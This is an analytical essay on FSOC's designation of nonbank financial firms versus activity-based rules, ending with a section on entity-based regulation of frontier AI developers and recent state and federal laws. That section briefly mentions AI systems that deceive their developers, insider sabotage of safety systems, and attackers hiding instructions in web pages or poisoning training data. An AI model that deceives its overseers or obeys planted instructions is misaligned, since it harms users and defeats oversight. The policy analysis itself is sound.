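Suppose FSOC's staff notice that many life insurers are again relying on notes that investors can refuse to renew. They would ask what might set off a wave of refusals, how the trouble would reach other firms, how large the effects could be, and whether those effects could significantly damage the wider economy. FSOC would trace the spread through the three channels it used in 2012 (exposure, asset liquidation and critical services) and through contagion, in which investors flee a healthy firm because it resembles a troubled one.

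If the answers were worrying, FSOC would turn to the existing regulators, including, in this case, the states. It expects most of this work to be informal and private, with its staff sharing data and encouraging an agency to change its rules or supervision. Even if only a few companies were involved, FSOC could seek a remedy that also covered others engaged in the same activity.

FSOC could also write to one of its member agencies about the risk and ask for a written reply by a set date. The agency would have to explain what it proposed to do, what effect it expected and how long it would take. With or without this exchange, FSOC could use its section 120 power to publicly recommend stricter standards. It would first check that someone had compared the costs and benefits, and that the recommendation fitted the agency's legal mandate.

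FSOC would normally consider naming a company only if the activities-based approach "cannot be, or is not" enough. The words "or is not" mean that FSOC could still designate a company when an agency could deal with the risk but fails to do so. FSOC would also have to meet a higher standard of harm. It can treat an activity as a risk if the activity could do "significant damage" to the economy, but a company must threaten "severe damage".

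A company under consideration would first go through a preliminary review and receive notice at least 60 days before FSOC voted on whether to investigate further. At this stage, FSOC would offer the off-ramp by identifying steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. An insurer, for example, might replace its short-term notes with ones that run for several years. If the steps were enough, FSOC could drop the review, and it would not announce the company's name unless the company had already done so.

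The off-ramp is one of the best ideas in the proposal, because it could achieve much of what designation is for without the cost of a new supervisor. GE Capital shows that a company will change its business to get out of designation. But a company could go back to short-term notes once the review was over, and FSOC's only protection would be to notice and start another review.

If the danger remained, FSOC would collect information from the company for an in-depth review. If the case for designation rested on material financial distress, FSOC would assess how likely that distress was, using measures such as market estimates of how close the company is to default. This assessment addresses the main criticism in Collyer's MetLife ruling. FSOC would assume a period of general financial stress and would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would use the estimate to judge the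 benefits of designation, and would designate the company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs.

For example, suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and a company has a 10% chance of collapsing in a crisis. Ignoring other causes of collapse, its chance of collapsing in any year is 0.5%. If its collapse would cost the economy $100bn and designation would halve the chance of collapse, designation would be worth $250m a year. If designation cost $400m a year, FSOC would not designate the company. But if the chance of collapse in a crisis were 20%, designation would be worth $500m a year and FSOC would designate it. The decision could depend on whether that chance is 10% or 20%, which few regulators could say with confidence. The proposal allows for ranges and for judgements that cannot be put into numbers, so the test need not be so mechanical in practice.

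FSOC would still face the difficulty over costs that it raised in the MetLife case, because the Federal Reserve would write a company's rules only after FSOC had designated it. If the company mainly does what banks do, FSOC could instead use the cost of the standards for banking groups with at least $250bn in assets. That would not help much with an insurer like MetLife.

FSOC would count harm to economic growth among the costs of a designation, and gains to growth among its benefits. More unusually, it would treat regulations that unduly hold back growth as a possible risk to financial stability. This makes some sense because borrowers find it harder to repay when the economy is weak. But it lets FSOC count the burden of regulation twice, once in deciding what threatens the system and again in deciding whether to act. It could also lead FSOC to spend time looking for rules to remove. Severe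 financial crises do lasting damage to growth, so growth is also a reason for strict rules.

If FSOC went through every step, the 90 days an agency has to answer a section 120 recommendation and the 180-day off-ramp would add up to about nine months, before counting the monitoring, the public comment or the in-depth review. FSOC acknowledged in the Federal Register that the proposal's main drawback could be delay in dealing with a company that designation would have handled better. FSOC would keep its emergency power to move faster, and it need not send a section 120 recommendation before considering a company for designation. The law firm Debevoise concluded in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

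### What is new since 2019

The 2026 proposal restores most of the 2019 guidance, and some of its ideas are older. The Treasury's 2017 report called for a likelihood assessment, a cost-benefit test and a clear off-ramp for companies that were already designated, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Report Proposing Changes to FSOC Designation Process*. FSOC would now offer an off-ramp before designation.

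| | 2019 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Activities first, then companies | The same |
| Harm needed to designate | Severe damage to the economy | The same |
| Work with regulators | Consultation and recommendations | Adds written notice and a request for a reply by a set date |
| Off-ramp before designation | Company could act on what it learned during the review | FSOC identifies the steps, and generally expects them within 180 days |
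| Likelihood of distress | Assessed as part of the benefits | The same, but FSOC says it will not need to find distress reasonably likely |
| Economic growth and security | Not a separate vulnerability | Considered in finding risks and in weighing costs and benefits |

The proposed guidance is less restrictive in one respect. It omits FSOC's 2019 statement that it expected to consider designating a company only in "rare instances", such as when no regulator had authority over the dangerous activity.

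The 2023 guidance applies until FSOC adopts a final version of the proposal. Comments closed on 14 May 2026. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), Treasury staff summarized the public comments for the council on 15 July, and FSOC was still working on the final text. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council voted on the budget and the minutes of its last meeting on 29 September, but it reports no vote on the guidance.

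Even a final version would be easy to undo, because it would not be a binding rule. FSOC has already replaced its guidance twice since 2012. The proposed text applies a lesson from the MetLife case by stating that any departure from it would need a reasoned explanation that acknowledges the change. A future council could still write new guidance, as the council did in 2023, so some supporters want legislation. ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomed the proposal and urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require FSOC to consider alternatives before it designates a company.

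### The end of the global list of insurers

International regulators also moved away from naming insurers. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a list of nine global systemically important insurers, which included AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. National authorities were supposed to supervise these companies more closely and prepare for their possible failure. Sullivan & Cromwell's *US Treasury Report on FSOC Designations* notes that the FSB decided in November 2017 not to publish a list for that year.

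In 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for insurance regulators, offered a replacement for the FSB's list of global systemically important insurers. Under its "holistic framework", supervisors watch for systemic risk across the whole insurance sector as well as at individual companies. They apply measures such as liquidity planning in proportion to an insurer's exposures, whether or not it is on a list. The FSB suspended its list while supervisors put the framework into practice, and in December 2022 it stopped identifying global systemically important insurers, though it kept the option of saying publicly that a particular insurer was systemically important.

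This is good evidence that regulators outside the United States, with no stake in the MetLife case, also came to doubt that a list suited insurance. It is weaker evidence for the broader position, because the holistic framework still covers individual companies as well as activities, and the FSB still publishes its list of systemically important banks every year. Banks depend on deposits that customers can withdraw at once, so a single bank can collapse within days. The FSB thus stopped naming firms in insurance but continued in banking, which fits the view of Borio and colleagues that the right target depends on how an activity fails.

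### What FSOC's work on activities has produced

Money market funds gave FSOC its best chance to show what its power over activities could do. In 2012 the SEC's chair tried to introduce stricter rules for the funds, but three of the five commissioners opposed her. That November FSOC published three options for public comment. The first would have funds let their share price move with the value of their investments instead of holding it at $1. The second would have them delay part of large withdrawals and set aside up to 1% of their assets to absorb losses. The third would have them set aside 3% and take other precautions. FSOC never made a final recommendation, because the SEC took up the work again.

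The SEC's July 2014 rules required a floating share price only for certain funds sold to institutions. They also let funds that ran short of cash charge for withdrawals or suspend them. Investors responded before the rules were fully in force. By October 2016 they had moved about $1 trillion out of prime funds, which lend to banks and companies, and into funds that hold mostly government debt. Naming a firm could not have caused this shift, because dozens of managers offered prime funds.

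The remaining prime funds were still fragile. In March 2020 investors withdrew about 30% of the money in prime funds open to institutions within two weeks, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, and the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme to support the funds. The funds' power to suspend withdrawals probably made the run worse, since investors had a reason to leave before a fund used it. FSOC had argued in the MetLife case that professional investors would react similarly to delayed withdrawals. The SEC removed the power in 2023.

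FSOC's pressure therefore produced a partial reform, and the SEC took nine years to correct the reform's worst feature. The threat of designation may have helped. In September 2012, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner suggested that FSOC could consider designating money market funds if the SEC would not act. An agency has more reason to cooperate when FSOC can turn to designation instead, so the activities-first approach may work less well if designation becomes so slow and difficult that no one expects it.

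It is harder to show that FSOC's work on asset management had a result. In 2014 it shifted its focus to the industry's products and activities, rather than whether large fund managers were dangerous. In 2016 it published its concerns about funds that promise quick withdrawals but own assets that are slow to sell. The SEC adopted rules on this later that year, but it had proposed them before FSOC published its concerns.

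The first review FSOC completed under the 2019 guidance concerned the secondary mortgage market, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dominate. They buy mortgages from lenders, turn them into securities and guarantee the payments. The government had controlled both companies since their near-collapse in 2008. In September 2020 FSOC concluded that distress at either company could threaten financial stability if it was not properly mitigated. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had proposed new capital requirements that May. FSOC supported them and warned against materially lower requirements, but it made no formal recommendation under section 120.

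The agency adopted its rule two months later and relaxed parts of it in 2022. FSOC's support may have made the rule easier to defend, but the agency had already designed it and was well on the way to adopting it. When two firms carry out most of an activity, a review of the activity soon becomes a review of those firms. This review was labeled activities-based, but the capital requirement it supported covered two companies and is an entity-based rule by the test of Borio and colleagues.

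## The case for keeping the power to name firms

Jeremy Kress and two colleagues published their defence of designation in 2019, after FSOC had released the last of the four designated companies and while it was preparing to put activities first. They want regulators to use both approaches, but argue that even well-designed rules on activities cannot replace designation. Kress had been a lawyer at the Federal Reserve, which supervises designated companies.

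### Danger from the mix of activities

The main argument for keeping the power to name firms is that a firm's danger depends on how its activities combine. Before 2008, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers borrowed through several short-term markets at once. They issued commercial paper (company debt that falls due within months), sold securities with a promise to buy them back soon, and drew on credit lines that financed mortgages until they could be resold. They used this money to hold mortgage securities that became very hard to sell. A regulator who set a sensible limit for each kind of borrowing could still have allowed a dangerous total.

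Lenders who doubt a firm also withdraw their money in every way they can. Kress and colleagues think two AIG subsidiaries faced demands for cash at the same time because both sets of creditors were reacting to AIG's weakness. Even the international insurance supervisors, when they first set out an activities-based approach in 2017, tentatively concluded that the exposure of an insurer's counterparties depended mainly on the particular firm.

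This is a strong argument for supervising whole firms, but that kind of supervision had already failed at all three companies. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the AIG group before 2008, and the SEC ran a voluntary programme that supervised Bear Stearns and Lehman as groups. Kress and colleagues would reply that the Federal Reserve has a duty to the whole system and can often see both sides of a transaction between large firms. That may well make it a better supervisor, but then the case for designation depends on who supervises as well as on what the rules target.

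### Are firms easier to identify than activities?

An activity-based rule has to describe the activity, and Kress and colleagues argue that regulators will always be behind. Lawyers can turn the sale or lease of almost anything into a secured loan, so no list of the forms of short-term borrowing is ever complete. Runs can also happen without borrowing. AIG's swaps required it to post more collateral as its credit rating fell, and investors in money market funds own shares in the fund rather than lending to it. A firm can also switch at once from a newly regulated activity to another, while a designated firm usually needs FSOC's consent to escape its extra duties.

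Kress and colleagues think it is easier to tell which firms are at least close to being systemically important. They cite two statistical measures that rank firms by how much they would suffer in, or add to, a crisis. Tested on data from before 2008, one placed all five large investment banks in its top ten. The other had Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Lehman, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac near the top by early 2005. But researchers developed both measures after the crisis, when they knew which firms should appear. Kress and colleagues also do not list AIG in either result.

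A regulator could also write a broader rule that covers any promise to pay cash at short notice, whatever its legal form. Kress and colleagues discuss one such proposal, which would treat all short-term borrowing as a form of money. They argue that American agencies could not use it because each oversees different products. Activities are therefore hard to define partly because of how the United States divides responsibility among its regulators.

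### Gaps between the regulators

FSOC can generally only recommend rules for an activity, and an agency may refuse to adopt them because it is too close to the industry it regulates, resents interference, or has other uses for its staff. Kress and colleagues warn that without a credible power to designate firms, FSOC would become "a glorified think tank".

They looked at eight areas that FSOC had described as possible threats and found no federal agency that could oversee any of them across the whole financial sector. In insurance, hedge funds and financial technology, the problem was a lack of authority. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance mostly to the states. After the crisis, Congress made hedge fund managers register with the SEC but did not let the SEC restrict how the funds trade.

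Too many agencies shared the work of regulating mortgages, securities, derivatives, short-term financing and cybersecurity. Securities lending alone involved the SEC, the Federal Reserve, two other federal bank regulators, the Labor Department and the states. When an insurer lends securities to a broker, the insurer's regulator can see only one side of the deal. Designation avoids much of this problem because the Federal Reserve's rules for a named company add to whatever other regulators already require.

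These gaps are a good reason not to rely on activity-based rules in the United States today, but a weaker reason to prefer designation in principle, since Congress could close them. Kress and colleagues also mention a case in which divided agencies acted together: in 2014, six agencies adopted a joint rule that made firms keep part of the risk when they packaged loans into securities. Congress had ordered the rule, and it still took four years.

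### What they concede to activity-based rules

Kress and colleagues accept that designation cannot deal with many small firms making the same mistake. Before 2008, many mortgage lenders too small to designate made similar bad loans, and firms across the industry used risk models that gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. Only a rule that covers every firm can correct such shared mistakes.

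Some dangers also arise from dealings between firms. Dodd-Frank required certain derivatives to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and pays each of them if the other defaults. Supervising one dealer's balance sheet could not have created that protection. Activity-based rules also give firms less to gain from moving business into a less regulated kind of company, as AIG did when it sold its swaps through a subsidiary with no insurance licence.

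To get these benefits, they would create a single federal agency responsible for financial stability, with power over banks, insurers and investment funds. They cite the United Kingdom and Australia as countries with a similar structure, and admit that existing agencies and the industry would resist the change. Designation would help such an agency too, because examiners inside several large firms would notice when those firms all took up the same new business.

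They reject the complaint that designation puts one competitor at a disadvantage. They call the disadvantage "a feature, not a bug" because it gives every large firm a reason to avoid becoming dangerous.

### Regulation by threat

In *Regulation by Threat* (2017), Schwarcz and Zaring base their defence of designation on that incentive. In their view, FSOC cannot identify precisely which firms would cause a crisis, but it does not have to, because naming a few warns the rest. Firms unsure where the line is will keep some distance from it, whereas a published formula would let them take every risk the formula missed. They compare this to how governments police tax evasion and antitrust violations by making examples of violators.

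The threat of designation also puts pressure on regulators. An agency that ignores a growing risk may have to share supervision of its companies with the Federal Reserve. Schwarcz and Zaring think this pressure helped bring about the SEC's money market reforms and changes in state insurance regulation.

Suppose an insurer could earn an extra $30m a year by issuing short-term notes, and designation would cost it $200m a year. If the notes raise its chance of designation by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is $40m, so the insurer does not issue them. If new procedures make designation harder, so that the notes raise the chance by only five points, the expected cost falls to $10m and the insurer issues them. FSOC has not named the insurer in either case. Its power deters firms only while they believe that FSOC might use it and that designation would be expensive.

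Schwarcz and Zaring acknowledge that a power to surprise and penalize companies sounds arbitrary. They would rely on FSOC's structure to control it, rather than on demanding judicial review or a cost-benefit test. Designating a firm requires broad agreement among members from different agencies, and FSOC has no regulatory territory of its own to enlarge. Its guidance at the time generally excluded companies with less than $50bn in assets.

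These safeguards protect well against an overreaching agency but less well against a council whose members owe their jobs to the same president. Vagueness is also a problem because a company can't shed a risk if it doesn't know which one worries the regulator. FSOC published its reasons for each designation, so the four named companies had a much better idea of what to change than the companies FSOC was supposed to deter.

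### GE Capital and the other three

GE Capital is the best evidence that the threat can work. In April 2015, less than two years after the designation, its parent, General Electric, announced that it would sell most of the business and seek its release, although no regulator had ordered the sales. By June 2016 GE Capital had shrunk by more than half, simplified what remained and sold the operations connected with short-term debt markets, which had been a focus of FSOC's concern. FSOC then voted unanimously to release it.

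Designation was not the only pressure on General Electric, which had needed government support for its borrowing during the financial crisis and was already shrinking its finance arm before FSOC acted. Designation probably made the cuts faster and larger, and gave the company a reason to focus on the risks FSOC had identified. Some of the loans went to Wells Fargo, which made a very large bank larger, but a bank with stable deposits is a safer owner than a company that borrows in short-term markets.

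The other companies provide weaker evidence. AIG reduced its debt, derivatives and securities lending before FSOC released it in 2017, but it had begun selling businesses years earlier to repay its government rescue. Three of the nine members who voted opposed the release. MetLife cut back some of its riskier activities while it fought its designation in court.

FSOC released Prudential even though it had not shrunk or simplified itself much. According to Kress and colleagues, the company correctly expected to be released once FSOC's membership changed. That could explain its behaviour after the 2016 election but not in the three years before, when nobody knew who would win. A simpler explanation is that designation cost Prudential less than breaking itself up would have. The Federal Reserve proposed capital rules for designated insurers in 2016 and still had not finished them in 2019.

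Large firms had much less reason to fear being named after the election. President Trump told FSOC to name no more companies during the Treasury's 2017 review, and by the end of 2018 no company was still designated. Kress and colleagues add that FSOC made no new recommendations on activities while it was abandoning designation, so for a time it used neither power.

It is less clear that regulators stopped acting once the threat was gone. Kress and colleagues credit Geithner's 2012 warning about money market funds with persuading the SEC to adopt part of what FSOC wanted. But the SEC adopted a later reform in July 2023, when FSOC's activities-first guidance was still in force and any threat to designate the funds would have been hard to carry out. The run of March 2020 had prompted that reform, so a crisis can be as effective as a threat in getting a regulator to act, but only after the damage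 is done.

### The 2023 guidance

In November 2023, under the Biden administration, the Financial Stability Oversight Council made much of this view official policy in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations*. The guidance put designation on an "equal footing" with the council's other powers by removing three conditions that the 2019 guidance had imposed.

FSOC would no longer have to try an activities-based approach first, because waiting for other regulators to act could prevent a timely response. It dropped the cost-benefit test, arguing that Congress had not listed cost among the factors to consider and that nobody can usefully estimate the benefit of avoiding an unpredictable crisis. It also stopped assessing how likely a company was to get into distress, saying that Congress had not asked for this and that such an assessment could start a run on the company.

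Assessing how likely a company is to fail could plausibly cause a run, because lenders would withdraw their funding if they learned that regulators thought it might fail. But FSOC can keep much of its analysis confidential, as it did with MetLife's information. The danger is greatest if the estimate leaks or FSOC has to defend it in public, so it is a better reason to keep the assessment secret than to avoid making one.

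The council also abandoned the 2019 definition of a threat to financial stability, which required "severe damage" to the economy. FSOC considered that definition too strict for a body meant to respond to emerging threats. In a separate document, the Analytic Framework, it defined a threat as events or conditions that could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity.

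The new guidance changed procedure only modestly, but it greatly changed what the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) would have to prove. Companies kept most of their procedural protections, including advance notice and a two-stage review. FSOC also said it expected to deal with most risks by working with other regulators.

By changing its policy openly, FSOC avoided the mistake over vulnerability that had lost it the MetLife case. The change did not remove the legal risk over cost, because Collyer had based that part of her ruling on the Dodd-Frank Act itself. FSOC has not designated a company under the 2023 guidance, so no court has tested it. The guidance made the threat of designation more credible on paper, but firms could see that a later council might reverse the guidance, as the 2026 proposal would.

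### A test for choosing between them

Borio and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that does not depend on American law. An activity-based rule suits cases where the activity could break down while the firms performing it stay healthy, and where a regulator could make it safe without considering what else those firms do. If the activity would break down because a firm failed, the regulator needs an entity-based rule.

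The same questions apply outside finance. Suppose hospitals across a country use the same unsafe procedure for giving a drug. Patients suffer even though every hospital is solvent and otherwise well run. An activity-based rule fits this case because a regulator can correct the procedure without examining the hospitals' accounts. Now suppose most hospitals keep their patient records with one computing company, which also runs several unrelated businesses. If a loss in one of those businesses bankrupts the company, the hospitals lose their records. A rule about how to store records would not prevent that, so a regulator has to examine the whole company.

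Borio and colleagues find that some financial policies are mislabeled. The Financial Stability Board describes its approach to investment funds as activity-based, but minimum liquidity requirements and borrowing limits apply to a fund's whole balance sheet, which makes them entity-based. Borio and colleagues also object to the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation", because it treats the activity as the right target before the source of the risk has been identified.

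Borio and colleagues think that large technology companies offering payments or loans need both activity-based and entity-based rules. Activity-based rules would hold them to the same standards as other providers. But one of these companies could also fail as a whole and take several services down with it. Borio and colleagues suggest that such companies may need to put their financial business into separate subsidiaries, so that regulators can supervise it closely without applying financial rules to everything else. Regulators would still have to make sure that trouble at the parent could not bring the subsidiary down, and would probably have to limit how the company shares customer data between its services. *Fintech regulation* (2021), an earlier paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also argues that there is a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules.

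Regulating both firms and activities can protect against mistakes in either approach. Limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the house's value makes losses less likely, and a bank's capital absorbs those that still occur. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz argue for using the two approaches together.

The test is clear, but it works only if the regulator understands how an activity might fail. With a new activity, the regulator may be unable to answer either of the test's questions. Designation guards against this uncertainty by letting the regulator watch the firms with the most at stake while it learns. But if the danger comes from many small users, the regulator will have been watching the wrong firms.

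### The designations that lasted

FSOC's designations of "financial market utilities", the companies that run clearing houses and payment systems, have survived every change of policy. Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to designate the systemically important ones. In July 2012 it unanimously named eight, none of which sued. They included the operator of CHIPS, a system for large payments between banks, and the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which clears nearly all trades between brokers in American shares.

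These companies are easy cases under Borio and colleagues' test. A clearing house's main business is the activity that regulators want to protect, so if the company fails, the activity stops. To name them, FSOC did not need the long chain of assumptions about investors' reactions that it needed for MetLife, whose services it thought other firms could mostly replace. The competition argument is also weak when a company has few or no close rivals.

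The utilities also had less to lose from designation than MetLife did. Most already had a close federal regulator, either the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, and Title VIII generally left that agency in charge while giving the Federal Reserve a say. Designation also lets them open accounts at the Federal Reserve and possibly borrow from it in an emergency. MetLife faced a new supervisor and unknown capital rules, with no comparable benefit. Kress and colleagues point out that even the Treasury, in the year it called for fewer nonbank designations, accepted that regulators needed entity-based rules to deal with the failure of one of these utilities.

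Title VIII also allows FSOC to designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity. Regulators must then write binding safety standards for the financial institutions that carry it out. This is a much stronger power than section 120, which lets FSOC only make recommendations. In November 2021 federal regulators suggested that FSOC consider designating activities involving stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, if Congress did not legislate. FSOC never did, and Congress passed a law on stablecoins in 2025.

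## AI: the case for naming large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in July 2025, brought the financial argument for regulating firms into AI policy. It proposes that laws on the most serious risks of AI should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than to particular models or uses. Ball, a policy researcher, had joined the White House science and technology office by the time the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

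The harms they have in mind include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that deceive their own developers. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They think the main job of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out how large the risks are, because experts disagree.

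### Why not the model?

American laws on advanced AI generally start from training compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Part of their objection would hold even if regulators could measure a model's capabilities perfectly, because some of the danger comes from parts of the company other than the model.

A rule about the properties of models would not cover some failures by developers. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on dangerous projects.

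Models can also be more dangerous in combination. A company might have a powerful autonomous agent with no useful information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about them. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent might be if it could query the weaker model. Kress and colleagues make a similar argument about the combined short-term borrowing of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

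Regulators could instead apply the law only once a model shows a dangerous tendency, such as consistently deceiving people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give companies a reason not to look for such tendencies. The public still depends on developers to investigate their own models, so a rule that penalized them for finding problems could do real damage.

These arguments show that a developer's duties should extend beyond its models, but not that the law has to select developers by size or spending. A law could cover any company that has trained one very powerful model and regulate how it handles its secrets, staff and other systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step, and American lawmakers have done something similar.

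### Why not the use?

Supporters of naming large developers object to activity-based rules mainly because users cannot repair a fault that arose in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, the business that runs it will probably not know, and may be the victim. Lawmakers would also have to predict the dangerous uses of a technology that can do a growing range of tasks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can cost more than rules on developers because they affect many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and many business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs or to services such as loans and insurance. They argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment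 to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

This criticism of HB 1709 is fair, but it is a weaker argument against activity-based rules in general. The bill dealt with discrimination, and much of its cost came from covering so many kinds of decisions. A rule for autonomous agents that can move large sums of money would affect far fewer users.

### A trigger based on spending

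Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law. It would cover any person or company that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better, so a company that spent more than $1bn on software for reading X-rays would not be covered.

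The $1bn figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a threshold based on spending on computing power alone. Because the test includes planned spending, the law could cover a company before it began an expensive training run.

They expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than one based on models, since the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. Legislators without technical training can also understand a budget more easily than a training method. A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and regulators would probably notice the attempt because there are so few firms at the frontier.

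Spending is harder to measure than this suggests, because a company may use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers, and it would have a reason to record more of the cost as customer service. That could matter for a company near the $1bn threshold, but one that spends $5bn on research could hardly report less than $1bn.

### What the companies would have to do

The trigger determines which companies the law covers, but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on those duties and suspect they may disagree with each other. A light version of the law would make companies disclose how they train and test models, guard against insiders, and use powerful systems internally. A stricter one could require written plans for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. Their most demanding example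 is nuclear power, where each plant needs its own licence and inspectors watch it continuously.

Attaching these duties to the company avoids having to decide when a model is new. A law requiring a safety report for every new model would depend on that decision, which is hard to make because developers constantly adjust existing models through further training, combine them and connect them to other software. A company-wide rule could instead require regular reports on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything the company is training, storing or running. Between those reports, the company would also report any decision likely to add serious risk.

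Ball and Ramakrishnan leave specialized systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognize faces, to other rules. They also leave identity fraud and the distribution of child abuse images to existing criminal law, and they accept that some uses of AI may need new laws.

Their hardest case is a future in which models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit that a rule for the largest developers would not be enough then, and that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They would also keep special rules for the frontier, because the most advanced systems would still create risks of their own.

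### How far does the comparison with finance go?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than the drug industry, because a developer has to keep monitoring a widely used system and defending it against attack. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, whereas what a drug company does after shipping a drug usually won't make that drug more dangerous.

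They also expect trouble to spread through a shared exposure, like that of the ten insurers. Hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies might use one AI system. An attacker could make it malfunction for many of them at once by hiding instructions in web pages it reads or planting malicious text in its training data.

The comparison with MetLife does not extend to insolvency. FSOC feared that MetLife would be unable to pay its debts, and the usual protections against that are capital and cash. An AI developer could do its worst damage while profitable, and more capital would not stop a thief from copying its models. The argument for naming AI developers is therefore closer to the standard in section 113 that FSOC never used, which does not depend on a firm being in distress.

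The argument also fits awkwardly with Borio and colleagues' rule of thumb, because an AI system can go wrong while its developer stays healthy, which by their test counts in favour of regulating the activity. So the case for naming developers depends on whether a regulator could make the system safe without examining the developer's security, staff and internal controls. It clearly could not if the danger is that someone will steal or sabotage a model, but it may well be able to if the danger is that a customer will use a sound model to commit fraud.

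A developer's financial failure could still matter if its customers had nowhere else to go. In an opinion piece on interest.co.nz, Mendonca and Baily suggest that "systemically important AI providers" should have to show that they have backup systems and that customers could replace them, rather than hold capital as banks must. These requirements would limit the harm from an outage or a bankruptcy, but would do little to prevent harm from a working model that helps an attacker.

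### How state laws choose the firms

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using a very large amount of computation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above $500m.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report about its model, whatever its revenue. Large frontier developers must also adopt a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under the definition reproduced by CounselStack, catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage.

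Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in early July 2026. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), it also sets the threshold for large developers at $500m. Large developers must publish a framework and update it every year, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that it must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also undergo an independent audit every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as a notable difference from California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

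New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large frontier developers to adopt a framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their frontier models across the country.

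These states cover any company that meets their definition, whereas FSOC has to study a company and explain why its trouble would harm others. The states' approach makes coverage predictable, but it also removes the way out that GE Capital used, because a company that meets the definition cannot escape its duties by showing that its models are safe.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of this with a single set of rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan listed no further action as of 9 September.

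The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents |
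| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI development over the past 36 months | Retain a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

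The bill includes affiliates' revenue and spending in a company's totals, which makes it harder to get under a threshold by splitting up. Its two upper tiers, $1bn and $10bn over 36 months, average about $333m and $3.3bn a year, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1bn a year falls between them. Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the thresholds, so a company that spends more on safety moves closer to the next tier.

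The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. This emergency power would apply to every frontier developer, so a company's size would determine only how closely the government watched it in normal times.

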